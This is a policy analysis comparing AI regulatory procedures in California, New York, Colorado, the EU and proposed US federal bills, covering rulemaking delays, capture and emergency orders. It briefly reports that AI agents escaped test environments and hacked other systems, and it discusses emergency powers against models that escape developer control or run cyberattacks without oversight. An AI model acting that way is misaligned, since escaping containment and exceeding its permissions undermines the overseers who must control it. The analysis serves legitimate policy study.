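Some of the fall in cost came from a change in accounting. The agency decided that businesses should already be following an established security framework under existing law, so it stopped counting some of the audit work as a cost of the new rules. This correction to the baseline was reasonable, but it made narrowing the rules look more valuable to business than it was. The agency also estimated, based on its own "knowledge and expertise", that its changes would cut audit hours by 25%.

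The rise in benefits is harder to accept, because the agency had weakened the audits and delayed them for many firms, yet expected them to prevent about 50% more harm. It cited the audits' cumulative effect in later years, but the original audits would have had one too.

The agency attributed all the benefits it quantified to the audits and risk assessments. It expected the automated-decision rules to cost $448 million over ten years but did not quantify their benefits, such as letting a rejected job applicant find out how a program had reached its decision. This made the rules appear to have only costs, and they were the part of the package that business groups most wanted to cut.

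### What the agency narrowed

The board told staff to cut back the draft in April 2025, and the agency published the new version in May. The main changes were:

- **Definition.** The rules now cover only tools that replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business avoids them if a person who understands the tool's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.
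- **Subjects.** The agency dropped its requirements on advertising based on people's behaviour, and stopped treating insurance and criminal justice decisions as significant enough to trigger the rules. It also deleted the term "artificial intelligence".
- **Reports.** Businesses no longer have to send the agency a short version of each risk assessment. They report how many they have done and certify that they did them, though the agency can still demand a full report.

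About 90% of the businesses that the draft would have covered no longer had to comply with the automated-decision rules, leaving an estimated 5,233 firms that did. The rules' first-year cost fell from $834 million to $143 million, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) quotes Urban describing the rules as "cut to the bone".

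The California Privacy Protection Agency received more than 575 pages from 70 commenters in a second comment period, according to National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*. Labour and consumer groups said the agency had abandoned workers. EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking* argued that companies could sidestep the rules by keeping a person nominally involved in each decision. The agency made no further substantive changes. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the automated-decision rules.

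### Capture, compromise or improvement

The record is good evidence of industry influence. Business groups asked for a narrower definition, recruited legislators to support them and got much of what they wanted. But this evidence does not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which also requires showing that the change moved policy away from the public interest.

The voters' measure is only a limited guide to what the public interest required, because it told the agency to regulate automated decisions without defining them. The most useful evidence comes from Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped write the measure. He told the April meeting that the drafters had taken the language from European privacy law but removed the word "solely" because they did not want "that huge loophole". The final definition restores much of the limit they had removed.

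But Mactaggart was the draft's strongest critic on the board, and he now regretted removing the word. He thought the agency was trying to regulate AI "through the back door of privacy", and warned that businesses would sue over free speech and the limits of the agency's statutory powers. Another member asked how voters in 2020 could have intended to regulate AI when most of them knew little about it.

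The agency's delay strengthened this objection. If it had met its 2022 deadline, it would have finished before ChatGPT made AI a major political subject. By 2025 the legislature was considering dozens of AI bills, and the governor could argue that a privacy agency should leave the subject alone. By the time a slow agency is ready to act, its subject may have expanded beyond its mandate.

The result was partly a compromise. The new definition closely resembles the middle of three options that staff offered the board, which they had based on European and Colorado law. Industry preferred a narrower one. Consumers also gained a few things, including a duty on businesses to explain how they will decide about someone who opts out. The governor and legislators are elected, so their intervention was partly the democratic control that procedure is meant to allow. It is a weaker example of that control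 when a lobby group writes the legislators' letter.

There is little evidence on whether the changes improved the rules. Some clearly helped, such as letting a business reuse a risk assessment it had prepared for another state. The agency explained many of the deletions by saying they would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", without addressing what consumers lost. The comment process exposed practical problems, but the threat of lawsuits gave the agency a reason to retreat from lawful requirements along with legally doubtful ones.

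### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but gives few details on how to do so. A code of practice was supposed to supply them by 2 May 2025.

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others took part from September 2024, and the experts published three drafts. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and campaign groups criticised this as privileged access. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

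The delay did little harm, because the Commission could not enforce those duties for another year. Nine months is also fast for a technical text with so many participants. The drafters could work faster because the code is voluntary, so they did not have to write one that could bind every developer and survive a legal challenge.

A developer that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the act. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code works much like the agency guidance that Parrillo studied, which firms that need a regulator's goodwill usually follow even though they could legally ignore it.

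### The Commission's procedure against developers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, require developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission must use its enforcement powers. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The enforcement powers took effect eight days before these detailed safeguards.

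The Commission can demand much more access than the voluntary US testing agreements guarantee. It may ask for a model's source code, its weights and the same access that the developer's own employees have. It can also order the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests officials run. Its decision must specify the type of access and the time allowed.

If the Commission uses outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer during at least the past 12 months. The developer can object to an expert who lacks independence or qualifications. This is a sensible protection against capture, though applying it strictly would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

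The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it can impose a fine. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. That limit addresses the information capture that Tran and colleagues describe, because a large developer cannot overwhelm officials with legal argument. The developer could still submit a great deal of technical material in the annexes, which only have to be "proportionate".

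The developer also has a right to see the file, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in them, with confidential passages removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file unredacted, but may not share it with the company. The Commission's internal documents are excluded. This protects rivals' secrets, but the developer's own engineers, who may be best able to spot a technical error, can't read some of the evidence.

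Anthropic had none of these rights when the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. But in an urgent case the Commission can also act quickly, ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the developer broke the act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The regulation sets no time limit on such an order.

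CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, objected to this power at the draft stage. Its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) argued that the act allows interim measures only against AI systems, meaning finished products, not the models inside them. If so, the Commission cannot give itself the power through an implementing regulation. The Commission kept it anyway. Its fastest power, like the Commerce Department's, could therefore have the weakest legal basis, and the first developer to receive an interim order will probably raise CCIA Europe's argument in court.

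CCIA Europe also complained that the draft did not give developers a hearing before interim measures. The AI Act partly addresses this by extending to model developers an existing EU right to be heard before an authority acts against a product. In urgent cases, however, the authority can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. A deadline for that later hearing, as in US aviation law, would have been a better safeguard.

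A developer normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. If the decision imposes a fine, the court can substitute its own judgement and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This resembles the UK system, in which most orders are reviewed for legality but fines are re-heard in full.

The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case, but the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the end of the infringement. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in court does not count. Recent cases under other EU digital laws took one to two years. The Commission opened proceedings against Apple and Meta under its digital competition law in March 2024 and fined them in April 2025. It opened a case against X under its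 online content law in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

The first test for AI may be the formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that the Commission plans to open as early as December 2026, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web. If the cases take two years, the models involved will probably be obsolete before the Commission can impose a fine, so its early access to new models may protect the public more than a fine would.

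### The postponed EU duties

The AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and a Council of the EU document explains that all the act's rules were due to be in effect by 2 August 2027. The National Law Review reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the two start dates for high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

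Missing technical standards were a major reason. The act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and relies on European standards bodies to explain what companies should measure. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline, and companies said they could not prepare without the standards.

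Politics also contributed to the delay. In mid-2025 the heads of dozens of large European companies called for a two-year pause, and EU leaders were increasingly worried about falling behind the United States and China. The missing standards gave opponents of the act a good practical argument for the delay they already wanted, so it is hard to say which cause mattered more.

A US AI safety agency would run the same risk if its statute made a testing standard depend on tests that a private committee had not yet written. The agency could avoid this if it had the power to issue its own temporary tests when the committee was late.

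### State laws that contain the duties

California's legislature put the main duties for frontier models directly into a statute, SB 53, instead of telling an agency to write rules. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days.

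Passing SB 53 as a statute avoided the years that the privacy agency spent on its rules, but moved some of the delay into the legislature. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, so the legislature took about 20 months from that bill's introduction to produce a law he would sign. A developer also cannot challenge SB 53 for poor reasoning, as it could an agency rule, because courts do not require legislators to explain their decisions. It would have to show that the law breaches the Constitution or conflicts with federal law.

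The weakness of this method is that it makes rules hard to update. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. If developers get dangerous abilities from models trained with less computation, legislators will have to pass another bill while the companies lobby against it. The duty to publish a framework should go out of date more slowly, but it lets developers choose many of the standards by which the state will judge them.

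New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties in the statute but also gives the state power to make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

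The act creates an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will receive ownership and business information from large developers and publish annual reports. Being part of an established regulator should spare it some of the start-up work that slowed California's privacy agency.

The department's record also suggests that it can write technical rules fairly quickly. It proposed cybersecurity rules for financial companies in September 2016, revised them after comments, and put them into effect in March 2017. A major update took about a year from proposal to final text in 2023. State law normally requires a 60-day comment period, but an agency can issue a temporary emergency rule first. However, the department knew banks well when it wrote the cybersecurity rules, and its new office will have to recruit people who understand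 frontier models.

Legislatures can also delay AI rules, as Colorado's did with its own statute. In May 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans. The attorney general had power to write detailed rules under the law. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026, but businesses and consumer groups could not agree on the changes. In August 2025, after a compromise collapsed during a special session, legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026 to allow more time for a rewrite.

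### Time from mandate to binding rule

Each timeline below starts from the vote or signature that created the mandate, or from the AI Act's entry into force. The causes given are judgements, because politics and procedure often overlapped. Seven cases are too few to establish a typical duration.

| Measure | Mandate | Binding | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California automated-decision rules | November 2020 | In force January 2026, compliance by January 2027 | 5 years 2 months | Starting a new agency, then politics; formal procedure took 10 months |
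| EU code of practice | August 2024 | Voluntary, published July 2025 | 11 months | Procedure: wide consultation made it ten weeks late |
| EU enforcement against model developers | August 2024 | August 2026 | 2 years | None: the act set this date |
| EU high-risk duties | August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028, as amended | 3 years 4 months to 4 years | Missing technical standards, then politics |
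| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | None after signature; politics had blocked an earlier bill |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 1 year | None after signature |
| Colorado AI law | May 2024 | First set for February 2026, then moved to June 2026 | At least 2 years 1 month | Politics |

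## Bills for a federal AI regulator, tested against the evidence

Congress has considered several plans for regulating frontier AI but has passed none. The most detailed is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would turn part of the Commerce Department into an AI safety agency. The department could write rules for frontier developers, license private assessors and suspend dangerous models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with two more members from each party. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House sent it to two committees the same day and had taken no further action by early September.

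A developer's duties would depend on its size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53, would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and a yearly outside audit of whether they follow it. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

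### Rules on a short deadline

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and both would answer to the president.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, create the licensing system for assessors, and define which changes to a model trigger new duties. Each rule would need notice and comment, and the bill does not exempt the rules from White House review or the Paperwork Reduction Act. Two full White House reviews and a 60-day comment period alone would take longer than 180 days. Agencies have met only about half of the deadlines Congress sets, and the bill specifies no consequence for missing the 180-day deadline.

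Developers would still have to publish their frameworks a year after the bill became law, even if the Under Secretary had not finished the rules. This is the main advantage of writing duties into a statute, as California did.

The independent assessments would be much more vulnerable to delay, because the largest developers do not have to hire an assessor until a year after the department licenses the first one. If the licensing rules came out on time in month 6 and the first licence took three more months, developers would have until month 21 to hire an assessor, and the first report could arrive as late as month 27. At the pace METR estimates, the length of task that models can complete would double more than seven times by then. If the rules took two years, the first report might not arrive until month 45.

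The bill also sets no deadline for granting the first licence. An Under Secretary who wanted to spare developers from assessment could process applications slowly. Bagley warned that courts seldom correct this kind of inaction by a captured regulator.

The Under Secretary would have to review the framework rules every year once they were in place. That should keep them from becoming as outdated as OSHA's decades-old industry standards, although each revision would need a new round of comments.

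Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The bill directs the official to consider improvements in algorithms, though these are usually a reason to lower the computing threshold. Anthropic (2026) recommended an initial computing threshold ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and suggested eventually basing the threshold on what models can do, but only Congress could make either change.

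Letting the thresholds move only upward is defensible because it stops the agency from extending its own power to small companies. But it also means that lobbying over the thresholds could only shrink the law's coverage.

### The private assessors

The bill's independent verification organisations are private bodies that would assess developers under a government licence. A developer would have to give its assessor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The assessor would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer would have less chance to negotiate changes first. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

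To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for keeping its methods up to date. It would lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough fix. This exception would give assessors a reason to report faults. The Government Accountability Office would also report each year on whether the assessors were independent.

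The main weakness is that each developer would choose its own assessor. The bill's rules for the yearly audits ban payment that depends on the result and any financial interest between developer and auditor, but the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest terms for licensed assessors to the Under Secretary's rules.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually good evidence on this problem. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

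The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. A smoke reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model. Still, the experiment suggests that the Under Secretary should consider assigning assessors to developers, if the bill's wording allows it. Anthropic, itself a developer, proposed something similar in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's plan for rating and assigning evaluators so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

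The standard assessors would apply has received less attention. Under the bill, protection against catastrophe is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings the public $20 billion in benefits a year. On a literal reading, it could pass with a 19% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $19 billion. The developer would not have to add a cheap safeguard that cut the risk in half. Congress could fix this by also requiring every precaution that reduces expected harm by more than it costs.

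### An emergency order, day by day

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in a specified way, such as by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

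The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice first, with a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger were too close for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The slowest sequence that the bill allows would run as follows:

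| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Last day to send the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Decision due on a hearing requested on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
| 55 | A court must have set a schedule if the developer sued on day 45 |
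| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it for up to 90 days |

A developer that asked for a hearing immediately would be due a decision by day 30. The Secretary would then have seven days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapsed. If the developer waited until day 10 to ask, the Secretary might have only five days. If there were no decision by day 45, the provisional order would end and the Secretary could not replace it with a final one, so the department would have a strong reason to decide on time.

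The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts. This would prevent repeated renewals like those the SEC once used to extend a trading suspension.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. That would have let Anthropic answer the evidence against Fable 5. But an official chosen by the Secretary could run the hearing, and the Secretary would make the final decision. The bill has no equivalent of aviation's separate review board.

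### The gap before court review

Under ordinary law, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the provisional order lapsed or the Secretary withdrew it before then, a judge might never consider whether it was lawful. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length could end before the hearing decision was due.

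The bill preserves lawsuits claiming that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. That wording fits a challenge to the law better than a claim that the Secretary misused it. A developer might argue, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, that the order punished it for criticising the government, and it is unclear whether the exception covers such a claim. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to bar constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway. Naming retaliation claims in the text would be safer.

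After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal trial court in Washington, which would have to expedite the case. The judge would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test, and the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. A developer that disobeyed the order would risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day, which the Justice Department would have to seek in court. Requiring the department to go to court should avoid most of the problems the Supreme Court identified in *Jarkesy*.

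Even a short order would be more accountable than the June letter. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, tell Congress within three days, state the conditions for lifting the order, and lift it once the developer met them. This should make it harder to use a shutdown to obtain unrelated concessions, such as computing time for government research, though the Secretary would still write the conditions.

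The public would see less than Congress. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, so a provisional order that simply lapsed could remain secret outside Congress.

### The ban on other routes

The FRONTIER Act would prohibit every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go straight to court if an official tried to use export or procurement law to do this. Among the AI bills, this is the clearest response to the events of June 2026.

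But whether the ban applies depends on the reason for the restriction. An official could say that the order was about espionage, military customers or a danger that was serious but not imminent. The developer would then have to prove that imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which would be difficult. The ban also wouldn't force the Pentagon to buy a model it distrusted.

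The definition of an imminent risk could also cause trouble. The bill defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk to be present or impending, but not the disaster itself. A Secretary could argue that any model with a lasting, material chance of causing a catastrophe poses an imminent risk. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide the question without deferring to the department.

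The bill is also ambiguous about Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, which was that other AI models could find the same software flaws. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which seems to support Anthropic's position. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. The government could cite that exclusion to argue that a rival model's answers aren't publicly available. Congress should settle the point, because the first emergency order may otherwise depend on it.

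The bill does less about a Secretary who fails to act or acts too late, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. An assessor must report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider the report. Requiring the Secretary to answer each report in writing within a few days would add little work and give Congress a record.

State attorneys general could sue over violations of the transparency and assessment duties, so a friendly president could not protect a developer just by telling the Justice Department not to sue. But if the Justice Department brought its own case, any state case over the same violations would have to stop. A weak federal lawsuit or a cheap settlement could therefore block a strong state lawsuit.

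### The June draft and the override of state laws

Obernolte and Trahan developed the bill from a 269-page discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and that the announcement of the Mythos model's cyberattack abilities partly motivated Trahan.

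The June draft would have established CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, in law, mainly to run evaluations and develop voluntary standards. It would also have protected whistleblowers who report dangers at AI companies. The July bill has no whistleblower section, which is a loss for an agency that would depend on developers for information, because employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. The June draft had no section on emergency orders, which the sponsors added after the Fable 5 shutdown.

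DLA Piper's *US Federal* reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, while several members of both parties supported it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum post by someone who went through every page with help from Fable, calls it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far.

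The draft's override of state laws would have expired after three years, returning the states' powers unless Congress renewed it. The override's supporters would have had to persuade Congress to do so, and might have had to offer stronger federal rules in return. A sunset clause on a safety rule, such as the chemical security standards, has the opposite effect, because supporters of regulation must persuade Congress to renew the rule.

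The FRONTIER Act drops the expiry date. It bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Much of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would probably fall within these areas. States could still protect children, apply their general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. The federal rules would be stricter in some respects, particularly for the largest developers, but slow rulemaking does more harm if states can no longer act while the federal agency prepares.

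### Anthropic's draft: persuading a judge first

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Its threshold for blocking a model was similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but its procedure was very different. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

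Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. That objection is somewhat overstated, because the judge would already have found a risk of imminent catastrophe. Still, a statute that lists only the harms of blocking a model would make a cautious judge more likely to refuse the order.

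Evaluators would register with the department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim says that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Gujarat experiment supports this concern.

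Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino compared the court procedure to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the burden of proof should not be so high that the government can never use it.

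Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who criticised the draft, replied that the workplace safety law is faster than Cimino's comparison implies. Under that law, the government can get a temporary order from a judge without telling the employer first, but the order lasts at most five days, so the employer soon gets a chance to answer. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous AI model offline before arguing its case, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

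A rough example shows when each approach works better. The figures are invented. Suppose a model earns $50 million a day, so a mistaken 45-day suspension costs its developer $2.25 billion. If a third of suspensions are mistakes, acting first costs an average of $750 million per case. Going to a judge first prevents the mistakes but keeps the model available for another two weeks. In the two-thirds of cases where the danger is real, a catastrophe might happen during that time. The two approaches cost the same when:

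**2/3 × chance of catastrophe during the wait × loss from the catastrophe = $750 million**

| Loss from one catastrophe | Chance during the two weeks at which acting first becomes better |
|---|---|
| $1.65 billion | 68% |
| $10 billion | 11% |
| $100 billion | 1.1% |

For a catastrophe that barely meets the legal definition, the regulator should usually go to a judge first. For a very large one, even a small chance of it happening justifies acting immediately. The example assumes that judges make no mistakes and that all of the developer's lost revenue is a loss to society, though many customers would switch to another model. Both assumptions favour going to a judge first, so the case for acting first is somewhat stronger than the table suggests. If a judge could rule in two days, the difference between the approaches would be much smaller.

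Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because it had faced two sudden government orders in four months. But Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. The government could therefore repeat the June order under the same law, while the new procedure for stopping a dangerous model would be slower. On this point the FRONTIER Act would protect Anthropic better than its own draft.

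Anthropic agreed to revise the draft's override of state laws after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino also accepted that Congress should probably reconsider the risk threshold. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research.

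### Constitutional limits

None of these bills would make developers get permission before every release. The FRONTIER Act licenses assessors, not models, and requires larger developers only to register and pay a fee. A broader law could license models, as Mark and Scher propose. Under either system, a company would usually have a stronger constitutional claim if the government suspended something the company was already selling than if the government refused its first application.

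The Constitution bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process is due by weighing three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards. For a frontier model, the private interest could be worth billions of dollars, the technical evidence may be new and disputed, and the government may be trying to prevent many deaths.

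The Supreme Court has often let officials act before a hearing in an emergency. In 1981 it upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down dangerous surface mines immediately, noting that a mine owner who asked for temporary relief would get an answer within five days. In 1988 it upheld the suspension of a bank president, although a decision could have taken 90 days after he asked for a hearing. But a grand jury, which was independent of the banking regulator, had already found good reason to suspect him and indicted him. A provisional AI order might have no outside check like this.

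*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) may be the most useful case for a developer. New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled for him because the law didn't guarantee a prompt decision afterwards and he could have served the whole suspension first. An 18-day AI order with a decision due on day 30 has the same flaw. The government would answer that the order prevents a disaster rather than punishing anyone, and that AI evidence takes longer to assess than a horse's drug test. A court could accept that, but Congress could largely avoid the argument by guaranteeing a preliminary decision within a week.

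Free speech law might require more. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to either allow a film or go quickly to court, where the censor bore the burden of proof. If judges treated the release of a model as speech, the FRONTIER Act's delay before court review would be hard to defend, and Anthropic's approach would be much safer legally. If they treated the model as a dangerous machine, *Freedman* would have little relevance. Mark and Scher lean toward the second view for model weights, but no court has settled the question. The Cato Institute closely examined the June draft's effects on free speech and did not think the draft created major new challenges. But that draft had no section on emergency orders, so Cato's assessment is less useful for the July bill.

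### Amodei's waiting period and the charge of capture

A November essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further than the company's October draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside frontier labs and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

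The waiting period would start automatically, so the agency would not have to prove anything to put the model's use on hold. The 60 to 90 days would be between half and four-fifths of the time in which, by METR's estimate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. That is a modest delay compared with the years a contested rule can take.

US merger law has used a similar method since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials who want to stop the deal must normally ask a court. An AI law could combine a waiting period with Anthropic's court procedure, so that a judge decided while the public was still protected. This would work only for dangers that testers could find before release, and the government would still need an emergency power for others. Developers would also argue over which models count as "much stronger".

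David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The charge is plausible in principle, because a waiting period could help these companies if it discouraged rivals from catching up quickly.

There is little evidence for it yet, because Amodei's proposal has not changed any policy. Anthropic's June framework would have covered companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, so most start-ups would have been exempt. The waiting period would also apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

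Safety advocates make the opposite charge, that Anthropic's October draft put the company's commercial interests ahead of effective enforcement. This charge is better supported, because the draft's terms for evaluators are weak. Anthropic also shared the draft confidentially with a few offices, so other groups had no chance to object until someone leaked it. Even so, Congress has not adopted the draft, and public criticism has already led to changes.

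Anthropic has also influenced negotiations in the Senate, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relays a report by the news site Punchbowl. The three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose more about their risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders. Whether this influence amounts to capture depends on whether the power Anthropic opposed was a good one, which is hard to judge because the senators have not published their text.

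None of the published proposals appears to require a log of officials' contacts with developers. The FRONTIER Act does not, even though it would bring the department into constant contact with a few very large companies.

### The safeguards compared

The delays below are estimates based on other agencies' records and the bills' own deadlines. The last column rates the evidence that each safeguard provides the protection listed, not the evidence for the delay.

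| Safeguard | What it protects against | Likely delay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment on general rules | Practical errors and decisions made only with insiders | About 1 to 2 years from proposal for a major rule | Moderate for correcting errors, weak for preventing capture |
| Full impact analysis | Rules that cost more than they are worth | Up to 3 years, mostly alongside other work | Weak for rare catastrophes |
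| Written evidence and a chance to reply before an order | Factual mistakes and invented reasons | 1 to 2 days | Weak to moderate: two AI cases, both involving Anthropic |
| Hearing by the department after an order | Mistaken orders that last for months | None for the public; up to 40 days for the developer | Weak: individual cases from other industries |
| Review of the emergency by a separate body | An agency judging its own decision | None for the public; about 5 days for the developer | Weak: used in aviation, but nobody has published error rates |
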